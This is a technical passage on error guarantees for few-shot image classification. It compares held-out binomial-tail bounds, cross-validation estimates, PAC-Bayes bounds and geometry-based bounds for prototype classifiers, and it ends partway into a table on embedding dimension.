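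Other work has aimed to reduce computing time. In *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, Høgsgaard (2025) constructed an optimal learner that never trains a classifier on more than 550D examples at a time, so its total computing time grows almost in proportion to n when D is fixed. For D = 3 that limit is 1,650 examples, so the method would not save time on an episode with ten or forty.

When no halfspace solves the task, minimising the training error reaches the optimal order without voting, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts. The proof uses the chaining arguments whose constants are too large for any realistic sample, so for a two-class episode with a few training errors, the exact counting of Leboeuf and colleagues still gives the tightest of these guarantees at 95% confidence.

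## Bounding the error of the one classifier an episode produces

The classical bound has to hold for any halfspace the learner might pick after seeing the support set. Once the learner has picked, the episode has a single fixed classifier. The queries weren't used to build it, so it counts as chosen before the query data, and each query is one toss of the biased coin from the derivation of the classical bound. A bound computed from queries doesn't depend on VC dimension, so it applies equally to a prototype classifier in 384 dimensions, a fine-tuned network with millions of weights, and a language model with ten examples in its prompt.

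### Fresh queries and the binomial tail

Suppose a user tests $h_S$ on m fresh pictures and it mislabels X of them. If its true error is p, the chance of at most x mistakes is

$$F_p(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i}$$

A high true error makes a small number of mistakes unlikely, so the observed number rules out values of p that are too high. The binomial-tail bound is the largest value that survives:

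$$\bar p(X) = \max\{p : F_p(X) \ge \delta\}$$

This bound fails with probability at most δ. For a fixed true error p, the bound lies below p only when $F_p(X) < \delta$, since $F_p(X)$ falls as p grows. Let x* be the largest number of mistakes with $F_p(x^*) < \delta$. The bound then fails only if X ≤ x*, which has probability $F_p(x^*) < \delta$. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) takes this bound from John Langford and describes it as tight among bounds that use only held-out mistakes.

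Take 30 queries and δ = 0.05. With no mistakes, the bound solves $(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$, which gives 9.5%. With three mistakes, an observed error of 10%, it is about 24%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 22% and 32% for the same two results. The Chernoff bound lies in between. It uses the divergence between two error rates,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

and states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the divergence between the observed rate q and the true error p (when p is the larger) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. It agrees with the binomial tail when there are no mistakes, but gives 28% for three mistakes in 30.

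| Fresh queries | Bound with no mistakes | Bound with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A classifier of any kind that makes no mistakes on ten queries has an error bound of 26%. The previous section's bound, from ten support pictures without a mistake, was 83% and applied only to lines in the plane.

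Query sets usually contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the classifier may have a different error rate on each, so the number of mistakes isn't exactly binomial. The bound still holds for the error that weights both classes equally, because Hoeffding proved in 1956 that the number of mistakes is less spread out when the error rates differ than a binomial number with the same average. For the error on cats alone, only the cat queries count, and 15 of them without a mistake give a bound of 18%.

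The queries also stop being fresh once someone uses them to choose a classifier. If a user builds ten classifiers, tests each on the same 30 queries and keeps the best, each bound needs a failure probability of δ/10. A perfect score then gives an error bound of 16% instead of 9.5%.

### What a benchmark's confidence interval covers

*Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) describes a typical miniImageNet evaluation as 600 episodes of five classes with 15 queries per class, so each episode tests its classifier on 75 images. That is enough to bound each classifier's error. For example, 24 mistakes in 75 would give an upper bound on the error of about 42%. Researchers instead average the 600 accuracies and put a confidence interval around the average.

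The variance of that average has two parts. Write σ for the standard deviation of the true accuracy a from one episode to the next, Q for the number of queries per episode and E for the number of episodes. By the law of total variance, if the episodes are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{E}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]}{Q}\right)$$

The first term is real variation between classifiers, which more queries don't reduce. The second term is the noise from testing each classifier on only Q query pictures, and it disappears as Q grows.

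This lets us estimate the spread between episodes from a published interval. Snell and colleagues reported an accuracy of 68.20% ± 0.66 for prototype classifiers over 600 episodes, which implies that measured accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. With the usual 75 queries per episode, testing noise has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 6 points in the true accuracies. Running 60,000 episodes would shrink the ±0.66 to ±0.07, but true accuracy would still vary between episodes by about 6 points.

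Lafargue and colleagues measured how much reusing images across episodes changes this interval, using 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine image collections. The usual method draws 600 tasks and lets images recur. The alternative uses each image at most once and stops when the collection runs out. A collection of texture photographs had 840 test images, enough for about eight tasks of 100 images without reuse, so the usual method used each image about 70 times. For logistic regression on the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used pretrained image encoder, the interval was 79.59% ± 0.52 with reuse and 84.00% ± 4.50 without.

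Averaged over the paper's results, the intervals without reuse are roughly four times as wide as those with reuse. (One sentence in the paper reverses this ratio.) For very large collections, the intervals without reuse are narrower. A set of 7.7 million drawings gave ±0.66 with 600 tasks and ±0.36 without reuse, because it has enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks.

Lafargue and colleagues recovered some of the lost precision by comparing methods on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for another, so the difference between two accuracies varies less than either accuracy. Without reuse, checking whether the two methods' intervals overlapped settled 57 of 135 comparisons, while paired differences settled 94. In one comparison, on traffic signs, the usual interval and the paired test led to opposite conclusions about which method was better.

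### Estimating the error from the support set alone

Outside benchmarks, a user with ten labelled photographs has no separate query set, since any further labelled picture would go into the support set. The user can hold back some of the support pictures as queries. With two classes and five shots, holding back two pictures per class leaves four queries and only three pictures per class for training, and the table above gives an error bound of 53% at best. With twenty shots, holding back half the pictures leaves twenty queries. If the classifier gets them all right, the bound is 14%, whatever the dimension of the embedding. This bound covers the classifier trained on the other half. Retraining on all forty pictures will probably give a better classifier, but the user has no guarantee for it.

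Cross-validation gives up less data. It splits the support set into parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Shimabucoro and colleagues, tested how close this and similar estimates come to the true accuracy for individual episodes. The tests covered five few-shot methods and three collections: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS (another set of small photographs) and Meta-Album, which pools images from many fields. For each episode, the estimates used only the support set and were compared with the accuracy on a much larger query set. For prototype classifiers on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet episodes, the query-set accuracy averaged 66.1%.

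| Estimator | Average estimate | Average absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out part of the support set once | 63.7% | 16.6 |
| Cross-validation with five folds | 64.0% | 9.0 |
| Leave out one picture at a time | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Bootstrap (train on a resample, test on the pictures it missed) | 37.7% | 26.5 |

The average estimates are mostly too low because each estimator trains on fewer images than the final classifier uses. Five-fold cross-validation was the most accurate estimator for nearly every combination of method and dataset, and its average error of nine points is close to the smallest the sample size permits. Estimating the accuracy of a 66%-accurate classifier from 25 independent tests would give an average error of 7.6 points. With five tests, the average error would be about 17 points, close to the result for a single hold-out.

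Leaving out one picture at a time can give estimates that are far too low on small support sets, although it should be nearly unbiased and is a standard choice in larger samples. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspected that it fails because it unbalances the classes. The picture left out always belongs to the class with four remaining examples, while the other classes have five. For prototypes, the expected squared distance from a new picture to a prototype includes the prototype's variance, which is the class's total variance divided by the number of pictures averaged. A prototype of four pictures is therefore further away on average than a prototype of five, even if both classes have the same centre. In the coin-toss example with 384 round Gaussian dimensions, the left-out picture is closer to the wrong prototype about three times in four, so the estimate is 24%, although the classifier's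 true accuracy is 50%. The effect was strongest for MAML, a method that fine-tunes a whole network on the support set. Its leave-one-out estimate on miniImageNet was 17%, below the 20% of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was 60%. Leaving out one picture from every class at once removes the imbalance.

Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude from the distribution of errors on miniImageNet that, whichever method and estimator a user picks, the estimate has at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. That conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-FS, five-fold cross-validation missed the accuracy of a method called R2D2 by 4.7 points on average, so by Markov's inequality at most 47% of its estimates can have been off by more than 10 points. However, an average error of nine points was more typical, and none of these estimates comes with a stated probability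 of failure.

A poor estimate of accuracy could still rank methods correctly if it errs in the same direction for all of them. The evidence is mixed. In the 2023 experiments, the estimated rankings correlated only weakly with the true ones, at most about 0.4. Picking a method for each episode by the leave-one-out estimate gave 64.3% accuracy on miniImageNet, below the 66.1% from always using prototypes. On CIFAR-FS it gave 73.3%, slightly above the 72.1% of the best single method. The 2023 paper expressed doubt that such selection could work well, but the journal version, published by Shimabucoro and colleagues in 2024, concludes that existing estimators are informative enough to choose a learner for each task. It still finds no reliable way to estimate the accuracy itself.

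Another approach is to assume a shape for the data. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings. For two round clouds with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance r apart, a classifier that knows the centres has error

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

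where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So the user needs only r and σ. The obvious estimate of r, the distance $\hat r$ between the two prototypes, is too large on average. In d dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r^2] = r^2 + \frac{2d\sigma^2}{k}$$

because the sampling errors of the two prototypes push them apart in every dimension. With d = 384 and five shots the extra term is about 154σ², so two identical classes appear to be more than 12 standard deviations apart. The formula would then predict practically no errors for a classifier that is wrong half the time.

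Bendou and colleagues subtract an estimate of the extra term before predicting the error, and report that the corrected prediction beats leave-one-out cross-validation on standard image benchmarks. They also prove that, in one dimension with known σ, the prediction has a 95% probability of being within 25 percentage points of the truth at five shots and within 12 at twenty. They argue that this guarantee extends to more dimensions if the data are projected onto the line through the two class centres. But the true centres are unknown, and projecting onto the line through the prototypes instead reintroduces the bias. The formula also underestimates the error in a real episode, because the prototype classifier uses estimated centres. If the true centres are 4σ apart and each class has the same spread σ in all 384 dimensions, the formula gives an error of 2.3%, whereas a prototype classifier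 built from five shots has an error of more than 25%. The gap is smaller for real embeddings, but it doesn't vanish.

### PAC-Bayes: measuring the choice against a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds use the whole support set both to build the classifier and to bound its error, as the VC bound does, but they replace the VC term with one that depends on what the learner actually chose. Before seeing the support set, the user fixes a probability distribution P over classifiers, called the prior. The learner then uses the support set to produce another distribution Q, called the posterior. To label a picture, the user draws a classifier at random from Q and applies it, with a new draw for each picture. Write err(Q) for the average error of classifiers drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

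$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

The theorem, in a form due to Langford, Seeger and Maurer, states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the support set, every Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\mathrm{err}_{train}(Q),\, \mathrm{err}_{true}(Q)\bigr) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}$$

Since kl(q, p) is at least 2(q − p)², this also gives a limit on the gap:

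$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Foong and colleagues give a proof that covers many PAC-Bayes bounds at once. In this case it starts with one classifier h, fixed in advance, with true error p. The number of training errors i is binomial, so the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\mathrm{err}_{train}(h),\,p)}$ over support sets is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\, e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(i/n,\,p)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{i}{n}\right)^{n-i} \le 2\sqrt n$$

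The unknown error p cancels. Because the prior doesn't depend on the support set, the same bound holds if we also average over classifiers drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual support set is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof then moves from P to Q. For any function f of the classifier,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[e^{f}\bigr]$$

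which holds because $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average under Q of $\ln(e^f P/Q)$, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Putting f equal to n times the divergence between training and true error gives the right-hand side of the theorem. The left-hand side follows from Jensen's inequality, because kl is convex. The only step that can fail is Markov's inequality, and it involves P alone. So the result covers every Q at once, including one that the learner picked by minimising the bound.

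Hoeffding (1956) also proved that the expected value of a convex function of the number of heads is no larger for coins with different probabilities of heads than for coins that all have the average probability. This result extends the theorem to episodes with exactly k pictures of each class.

### Comparing the divergence with the VC term

If the prior spreads its probability evenly over N classifiers and the learner picks one, the divergence is ln N, the same term as in the bound for a finite family. The divergence is smaller when the learner keeps many classifiers. Suppose the learner keeps the whole prior except for the classifiers that make training errors, and write s for the share of the prior that remains. The divergence is then ln(1/s), and the theorem becomes

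$$\mathrm{err}_{true}(Q) \le 1 - \left(\frac{\delta s}{2\sqrt n}\right)^{1/n}$$

This bound is below 50% when s, the fraction of the prior's classifiers that fit all n labels, is greater than $2^{-n} \cdot 2\sqrt n/\delta$. At δ = 0.05, s must be greater than about one in eight for ten examples, but only about one in four billion for forty.

Each classifier in the prior gives the n support pictures exactly one labelling, so the shares of the prior belonging to all $2^n$ labellings add up to 1, and the average share is $2^{-n}$. The guarantee therefore beats guessing only if the true labelling's share is at least about 126 times the average at ten examples, or 253 times at forty. If coin tosses determine the labels, the prior can't systematically give them a larger share, and the theorem rarely gives a bound below 50%. The VC term is the same for every labelling of the support set, so it can't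 distinguish labellings with a large share of the prior from average ones.

The dimension can also drop out when the distributions are continuous. If P and Q are Gaussians over the weights of a halfspace, with the same variance σ² in every direction and centres $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\mu_Q - \mu_P\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The bound depends on how far the learner moved from the centre of the prior P, measured in units of σ. A prior centred far from any good classifier makes the bound vacuous, but the bound still holds. The user has to choose a good P without looking at the support set, and the natural way to do this is to learn P from earlier tasks.

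The theorem bounds the error of a classifier drawn from Q anew for each picture, which few people would deploy. A standard argument extends the bound to a fixed classifier, the majority vote of Q. When the vote mislabels a picture, at least half of Q mislabels it, so the error of the vote is at most twice the average error of Q. If Q is a Gaussian over the weights of a halfspace, with any offset treated as one of the weights, the vote is the halfspace whose weights are the mean of Q. A learner can therefore bound the error of the prototype classifier by centring Q on it. The doubling can make the bound useless, since a 30% bound on the average error becomes a 60% bound on the error of the vote, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing at random between two classes.

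Even with no learning (Q = P), the theorem is looser than a held-out bound. With no errors on ten examples, it bounds the error rate at 38%, compared with 26% from the binomial tail, because of the factor $2\sqrt n$.

### Which bound is tighter at thirty examples

With a small support set, we can therefore either hold out examples, which weakens the classifier, or use a PAC-Bayes bound, which draws on every example but contains extra terms. Foong and colleagues compared the two approaches at 30 examples and δ = 0.1, after optimising both as far as they could.

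Each artificial task labelled points in an interval by whether a random smooth curve was above or below zero. For each PAC-Bayes bound, a separate neural network learned from 80,000 such tasks to turn a dataset into a prior and a posterior over classifiers that made the bound as small as possible. Another network learned to produce the classifier for the held-out bounds. The comparison used 1,024 new tasks, on which the bounds remain valid because the networks were trained without the new data and then fixed.

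The PAC-Bayes learners could also use part of each dataset to set the prior. In the split that worked best, they used 12 of the 30 points to set the prior and all 30 to determine the posterior, and the bound used the training error on the other 18. The held-out learner trained on 12 points and tested on 18.

The binomial-tail bound, with 12 points for training and 18 held out, gave the tightest guarantees. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were looser than this but slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound on held-out points. However, the held-out learner's true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner at the same split, because it had learned from 12 points instead of 30.

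Part of the explanation is a limit that Foong and colleagues proved. PAC-Bayes bounds of this type differ in the convex function, such as kl, that compares training error with true error. Whichever function the user fixes in advance, the bound is on average no tighter than the kl version without its $2\sqrt n$ factor. With Q = P, that version reduces to the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial tail whenever some but not all answers are wrong. For one mistake in 18 at δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 24% and the binomial tail is 20%. Foong and colleagues left open whether some choice of function always reaches the limit, and whether a different kind of PAC-Bayes bound could match the binomial tail.

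These results come from one-dimensional inputs and an unusually large number of earlier tasks from the same source, so they show what is achievable under favourable conditions and may not carry over to photographs.

### A hundred examples and a large network

Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, applied PAC-Bayes bounds to large networks by using the support set to determine very few parameters. They took seven copies of a CLIP image encoder with 88 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, and averaged them into one network for a new dataset. In the simplest methods, the 100 labelled examples determined only the seven weights of this average. The prior was a Gaussian centred on equal weights, with variance 0.05. Moving all seven weights by 0.1 gives a divergence of only 0.7, which doesn't depend on the encoder's 88 million parameters.

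On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple version had a true error of 25% and a bound of 49%, compared with a 90% error for guessing. Methods that learn separate merging weights for each layer were more accurate, but their divergence was so large that the square-root form of the bound exceeded 200%. Using half the examples to set the prior solved this problem on some datasets, including MNIST, where the error was 12% and the bound 31%.

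Kim and colleagues applied the square-root form of the bound to the language model Mistral-7B with 100 examples. When they used the model as it was, with nothing learned and so no divergence, the bound added 20.5 points to the observed error. When they learned merging weights, it added between 20.5 and 25.4 points across 15 tasks. Choosing the classifier from the data therefore added at most five points, and the other 20.5 came from having only 100 examples.

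They call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 100%, which is a weak standard for the seven of the 15 language tasks that have two possible answers. On four of those seven, the bound was above 50%, so it did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. The paper's main results also leave out the datasets on which merging failed to improve accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found that PAC-Bayes with half the data in the prior usually gave a tighter guarantee than training on one half and testing on the other, the opposite of what Foong and colleagues found. The form of the held-out bound may explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues describe theirs as a Chernoff bound, which Foong and colleagues also found slightly looser than PAC-Bayes. Using the binomial tail instead could change the result. For a classifier that makes six mistakes on 50 held-out digits (12%), it bounds the error at 24% even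 at 97.5% confidence, which is tighter than the 31% from PAC-Bayes.

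## Bounds that use the geometry of the embeddings

Held-out and PAC-Bayes bounds hold whatever the images look like. If we assume something about how widely each class's embeddings spread around their centre, we can calculate the prototype classifier's error rate directly, and the result does not depend on the VC dimension D.

The classical bound depends on D because it covers every halfspace. The prototype classifier always puts its boundary halfway between two class averages, so its mistakes come from averages that are far from the true class centres and from new pictures that are far from their own centre. Both distances depend on how spread out the classes are.

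Ten pictures aren't enough to determine the centres and spreads, which are properties of the source. Most of the results below therefore explain why few-shot classification works when it does, but few let a user certify a particular classifier. Most also bound the task average, not the episode error.

### Margin in place of dimension

A classical way to get a bound that does not depend on the embedding dimension is to require a margin. Suppose all embeddings lie within distance R of the origin, and consider halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A halfspace labels a set of points with margin γ if every point is on the correct side and at least γ from the boundary. Halfspaces can produce all $2^m$ labellings of m points with margin γ only if $m \le R^2/\gamma^2$.

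To prove this, let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and let each label $y_i$ be +1 or −1. Margin γ means that $y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge \gamma$ for every point. Adding these inequalities gives

$$m\gamma \le w \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i \le \Bigl\|\sum_i y_i x_i\Bigr\|$$

If we choose the labels by coin toss, the cross terms in the squared length of the sum average to zero, so the mean squared length is $\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 \le mR^2$. Some labelling must therefore have a sum no longer than $R\sqrt m$. For that labelling, $m\gamma \le R\sqrt m$, so $m \le R^2/\gamma^2$.

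In bounds for classifiers with a margin, $R^2/\gamma^2$ takes the place of D. In one standard version, for a margin γ fixed in advance and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ every such halfspace satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{true} \le \mathrm{err}_{\gamma} + \frac{2R}{\gamma\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\mathrm{err}_\gamma$ is the share of support examples that are on the wrong side or closer than γ to the boundary.

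This doesn't help at few-shot sizes. If no support example violates the margin, γ can't exceed R, so with forty examples and δ = 0.05 the bound is at least 51%. Wide margins are also easy to obtain in high dimensions. If n embeddings have length R and are orthogonal, some halfspace separates them with margin $R/\sqrt n$ whatever their labels, and the middle term alone is then 200%. Ten random vectors in 384 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a margin of about that size would appear even for the classes labelled by coin toss.

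### Two round classes

We can get much further by modelling the classes as Bendou and colleagues did, but with estimated centres instead of known ones. Suppose cat embeddings form a round Gaussian cloud around a centre $\mu_1$, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and dog embeddings form an identical cloud around $\mu_2$, at distance Δ. Let z be the embedding of a new cat. The prototype classifier is right when the quantity

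$$M = \|z - c_2\|^2 - \|z - c_1\|^2 = 2\,(c_1 - c_2)\cdot\Bigl(z - \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}\Bigr)$$

is positive. Call it the prototype margin.

Let $u = c_1 - c_2$ and let v be the vector in the last bracket, so that M = 2u·v. Each prototype averages k embeddings and so has variance σ²/k per direction. Therefore u has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and variance 2σ²/k per direction, while v has mean $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)/2$ and variance σ²(1 + 1/(2k)) per direction. An error in $c_1$ moves u and v in opposite directions and an error in $c_2$ moves them in the same direction, so the two effects on their covariance cancel. For Gaussian vectors, zero covariance means that u and v are independent.

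The mean of M is therefore Δ². For the variance, we use the rule that the product of two independent numbers a and b has variance $\mathbb{E}[a]^2\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}[b]^2\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(a)\mathrm{Var}(b)$. Adding up over the d directions and multiplying by 4 gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = 4\Delta^2\sigma^2\Bigl(1 + \frac1k\Bigr) + \frac{8d\sigma^4}{k}\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{2k}\Bigr)$$

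The Δ² term comes mainly from the spread of new pictures along the line between the centres, and it remains no matter how many shots there are. The d term comes from chance alignment, in any direction, between the prototypes' errors and the new picture's deviation from its centre. The dimension appears only in this term, and its effect shrinks as the number of shots grows.

With many dimensions, M is close to normally distributed, so the error is approximately

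$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M)}}\right)$$

with Φ as in the previous section. Take Δ = 4σ and d = 60. At one shot the variance is 848σ⁴, so its square root is about 29σ² against a mean of 16σ², and the error is 29%. At five shots it is 12%, at twenty shots 5%, and with unlimited shots 2%. An exact calculation changes these figures by less than one percentage point.

The classical bound gives no information about 60-dimensional embeddings at one, five or twenty shots. For these two classes, a prototype classifier built from five pictures of each is right about 88% of the time on average. Under the model, about 95% of five-shot support sets produce a classifier with a true error below roughly 17%.

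The normal approximation relies on the shape of the clouds. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, needs only the mean and variance of M:

$$\mathrm{err} \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M) + \Delta^4}$$

For the same two classes this gives 77% at one shot, 42% at five and 26% at twenty. It drops below 50% at four shots.

### A theorem for randomly chosen classes

Cao and colleagues used the same inequality to bound the expected accuracy of the prototype classifier over randomly chosen pairs of classes. They assumed that every class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which lists the variances of the embedding's coordinates within a class and how those coordinates vary together. The matrix Σ does the same for the class centres. The trace Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal, so Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the centres. Their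 theorem, with one correction, is

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2}{8\left(1+\frac1k\right)^2\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2) + 16\left(1+\frac1k\right)\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma) + \mathbb{E}[\Delta^4]}$$

where the last term averages over pairs of classes. The printed theorem has $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$ in the middle term, but the lemma from which it follows gives $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma)$. A check on units shows that the lemma is right. Doubling every embedding changes no prediction and multiplies all the other terms by 16, but it would multiply $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$ by only 4.

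Cao and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the bound improves quickly over the first few shots and then levels off. They also concluded that, if training pushes the embedding towards a higher value of the bound, training with few shots should mostly reduce the spread within each class, while training with many shots should mostly move the classes apart. In their experiments, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance did fall as the number of training shots rose, on all three datasets and with both network designs.

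The theorem's numerical guarantee is weak. If every pair of classes looks like the two round clouds above, it compares with the other calculations as follows.

| Shots per class | Error, normal approximation | Limit from Cantelli, exact variance | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 77% | 89% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% | 77% |
| 20 | 5% | 26% | 72% |
| unlimited | 2% | 20% | 70% |

Most of the looseness comes from how Cao and colleagues bounded the variance of the difference between the new picture's distances to the two prototypes. These distances share most of their randomness, which cancels in the subtraction, but the bound treats them as if they might move in opposite directions. As a result, a term proportional to d remains even with unlimited shots, whereas in the exact formula that term goes to zero.

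Averaging over pairs of classes limits the guarantee in a second way. Some pairs of randomly chosen classes are closer together than others, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^4]$ exceeds $4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2$, the square of the average Δ². If the class centres are normally distributed along a single line, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^4]$ is three times this square, and the theorem can't guarantee more than 33% accuracy even if all embeddings within each class are identical. If the centres are normally distributed with equal variance in r directions, the ceiling is r/(r + 2), or 97% for 60 directions.

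*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (Hou and Sato, 2021) removes the assumptions that classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix. Its bound contains a new term, the variance of the embeddings' squared lengths, which the paper uses to explain why dividing each embedding by its length helps. A network trained as an ordinary classifier tends to stretch each class along the line from the origin to its centre, and this rescaling removes much of the stretch. In the paper's experiments, rescaling and reducing the ratio of within-class to between-class variance together made a standard pretrained network as good as one trained on episodes.

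However, the bound is never informative for two classes. Its denominator includes both $4(\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2)^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^4]$, where μ is the average of the class centres. Each of these terms is at least as large as the numerator, $4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2$, so the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

### Variance along the line between the centres

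A simpler measure of spread needs no assumption about shape. The class-distance-normalised variance of two classes is

$$V = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $v_j$ is the average squared distance between an embedding of class j and the class centre. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, use a version with only one class's variance in the numerator. The expected error of the prototype classifier is at most a constant times (1 + 1/k)V, so compact, well-separated classes are easy to learn from a few examples. Networks trained for a long time on labelled classes tend to have this geometry, because the embeddings of each training class contract towards their centre, a phenomenon known as neural collapse.

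V adds up the variance in all directions, although most of it may be harmless. For the two round clouds, V is 2 × 60/16 = 7.5, which makes the bound useless even though a classifier with unlimited shots would be 98% accurate. Galanti and colleagues call their bounds typically loose and offer them as a proof of concept.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, keep only the variance that can change a decision. If s² is the variance of cat embeddings along the line through the two centres, the directional variance is

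$$\tilde V = \frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With unlimited shots the prototypes coincide with the centres, and the classifier mislabels a cat only if the cat lies more than Δ/2 from its own centre in the direction of the dogs. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of this:

$$\mathrm{err} \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \Delta^2/4} = \frac{4\tilde V}{1 + 4\tilde V} \le 4\tilde V$$

The 4 is the smallest possible constant without further assumptions about the classes. Suppose Δ = 4 and s = 1, so $\tilde V$ = 1/16 and the middle expression is 20%. Suppose also that 20% of the cats lie exactly on the boundary, at distance 2 from their centre towards the dogs, and the other 80% lie at distance 0.5 on the far side. Their mean is then the centre, and their variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Moving the boundary cats slightly further towards the dogs makes the classifier wrong on almost exactly 20% of cats.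 If the cats were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, it would be wrong on about 2%.

The main theorem of Luthra and colleagues adds the effect of estimating the centres from k examples. For two classes with equal total variance it states that, for k of at least 10, the expected error is at most

$$4\tilde V + \left(\sqrt{\frac{4V^2 + V}{k}} + \sqrt{\frac{V}{k}} + \sqrt{\frac{\Theta + 2(k-1)V^2}{k^3}}\right)^2$$

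where Θ adds up the two classes' average fourth power of the distance to the centre and divides by Δ⁴. $\tilde V$ here is the average over the two classes. The theorem doesn't cover one or five shots. At twenty shots, with a directional variance of 1/32, it gives a limit below 50% only if V is less than about 0.7, so the total variance still matters a lot at this size.

On the round clouds, the theorem's bound falls below 50% at about 1,350 shots per class, whereas the bound from Cantelli's inequality with the exact variance does so at four. The difference comes from the 4V² term, which is about 120 times larger than the corresponding term in the exact variance. The 4V² term is computed as if all the within-class variance lay in a single direction, the case in which the prototypes' errors and the new picture's deviation are most likely to line up.

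Luthra and colleagues tested the idea on encoders they trained on miniImageNet with four self-supervised methods, which use no labels. During training, the directional variance fell from between 1/2 and 2 to between 1/32 and 1/8, while V fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The limit $4\tilde V$ on the error therefore fell from above 100%, which guarantees nothing, to between 12.5% and 50%.

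They also evaluated the theorem for pretrained encoders on random pairs of miniImageNet classes, repeating each measurement five times. At moderate numbers of shots, the theorem's bound fell below 50%, while the group's 2025 bound stayed above 50%. Some of the encoders had been trained on ImageNet, so their training data included the miniImageNet classes. Computing the bound also requires the variances and the distance between centres, which a user with ten or twenty images per class can estimate only roughly.

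### Does a low-dimensional embedding help?

Cao and colleagues argued from the VC bound that an embedding should have fewer dimensions when there are fewer shots. Other researchers have concluded that high dimension makes few-shot learning possible. The variance formula shows that these conclusions concern different questions.

"More dimensions" can mean two things. If the noise σ in each direction stays the same, every extra direction adds noise, and the variance of M grows with d. If the total spread S = dσ² stays the same, the extra directions dilute the noise. Substituting σ² = S/d gives

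$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \frac1d\left[4\Delta^2 S\Bigl(1 + \frac1k\Bigr) + \frac{8S^2}{k}\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{2k}\Bigr)\right]$$

which falls in proportion to 1/d. The table starts from the 60-dimensional example and changes d in both ways, with Δ held fixed.

| Dimensions | Same noise per direction, 1 shot | Same noise per direction, 5 shots | Same total spread, 1 shot | Same total spread, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
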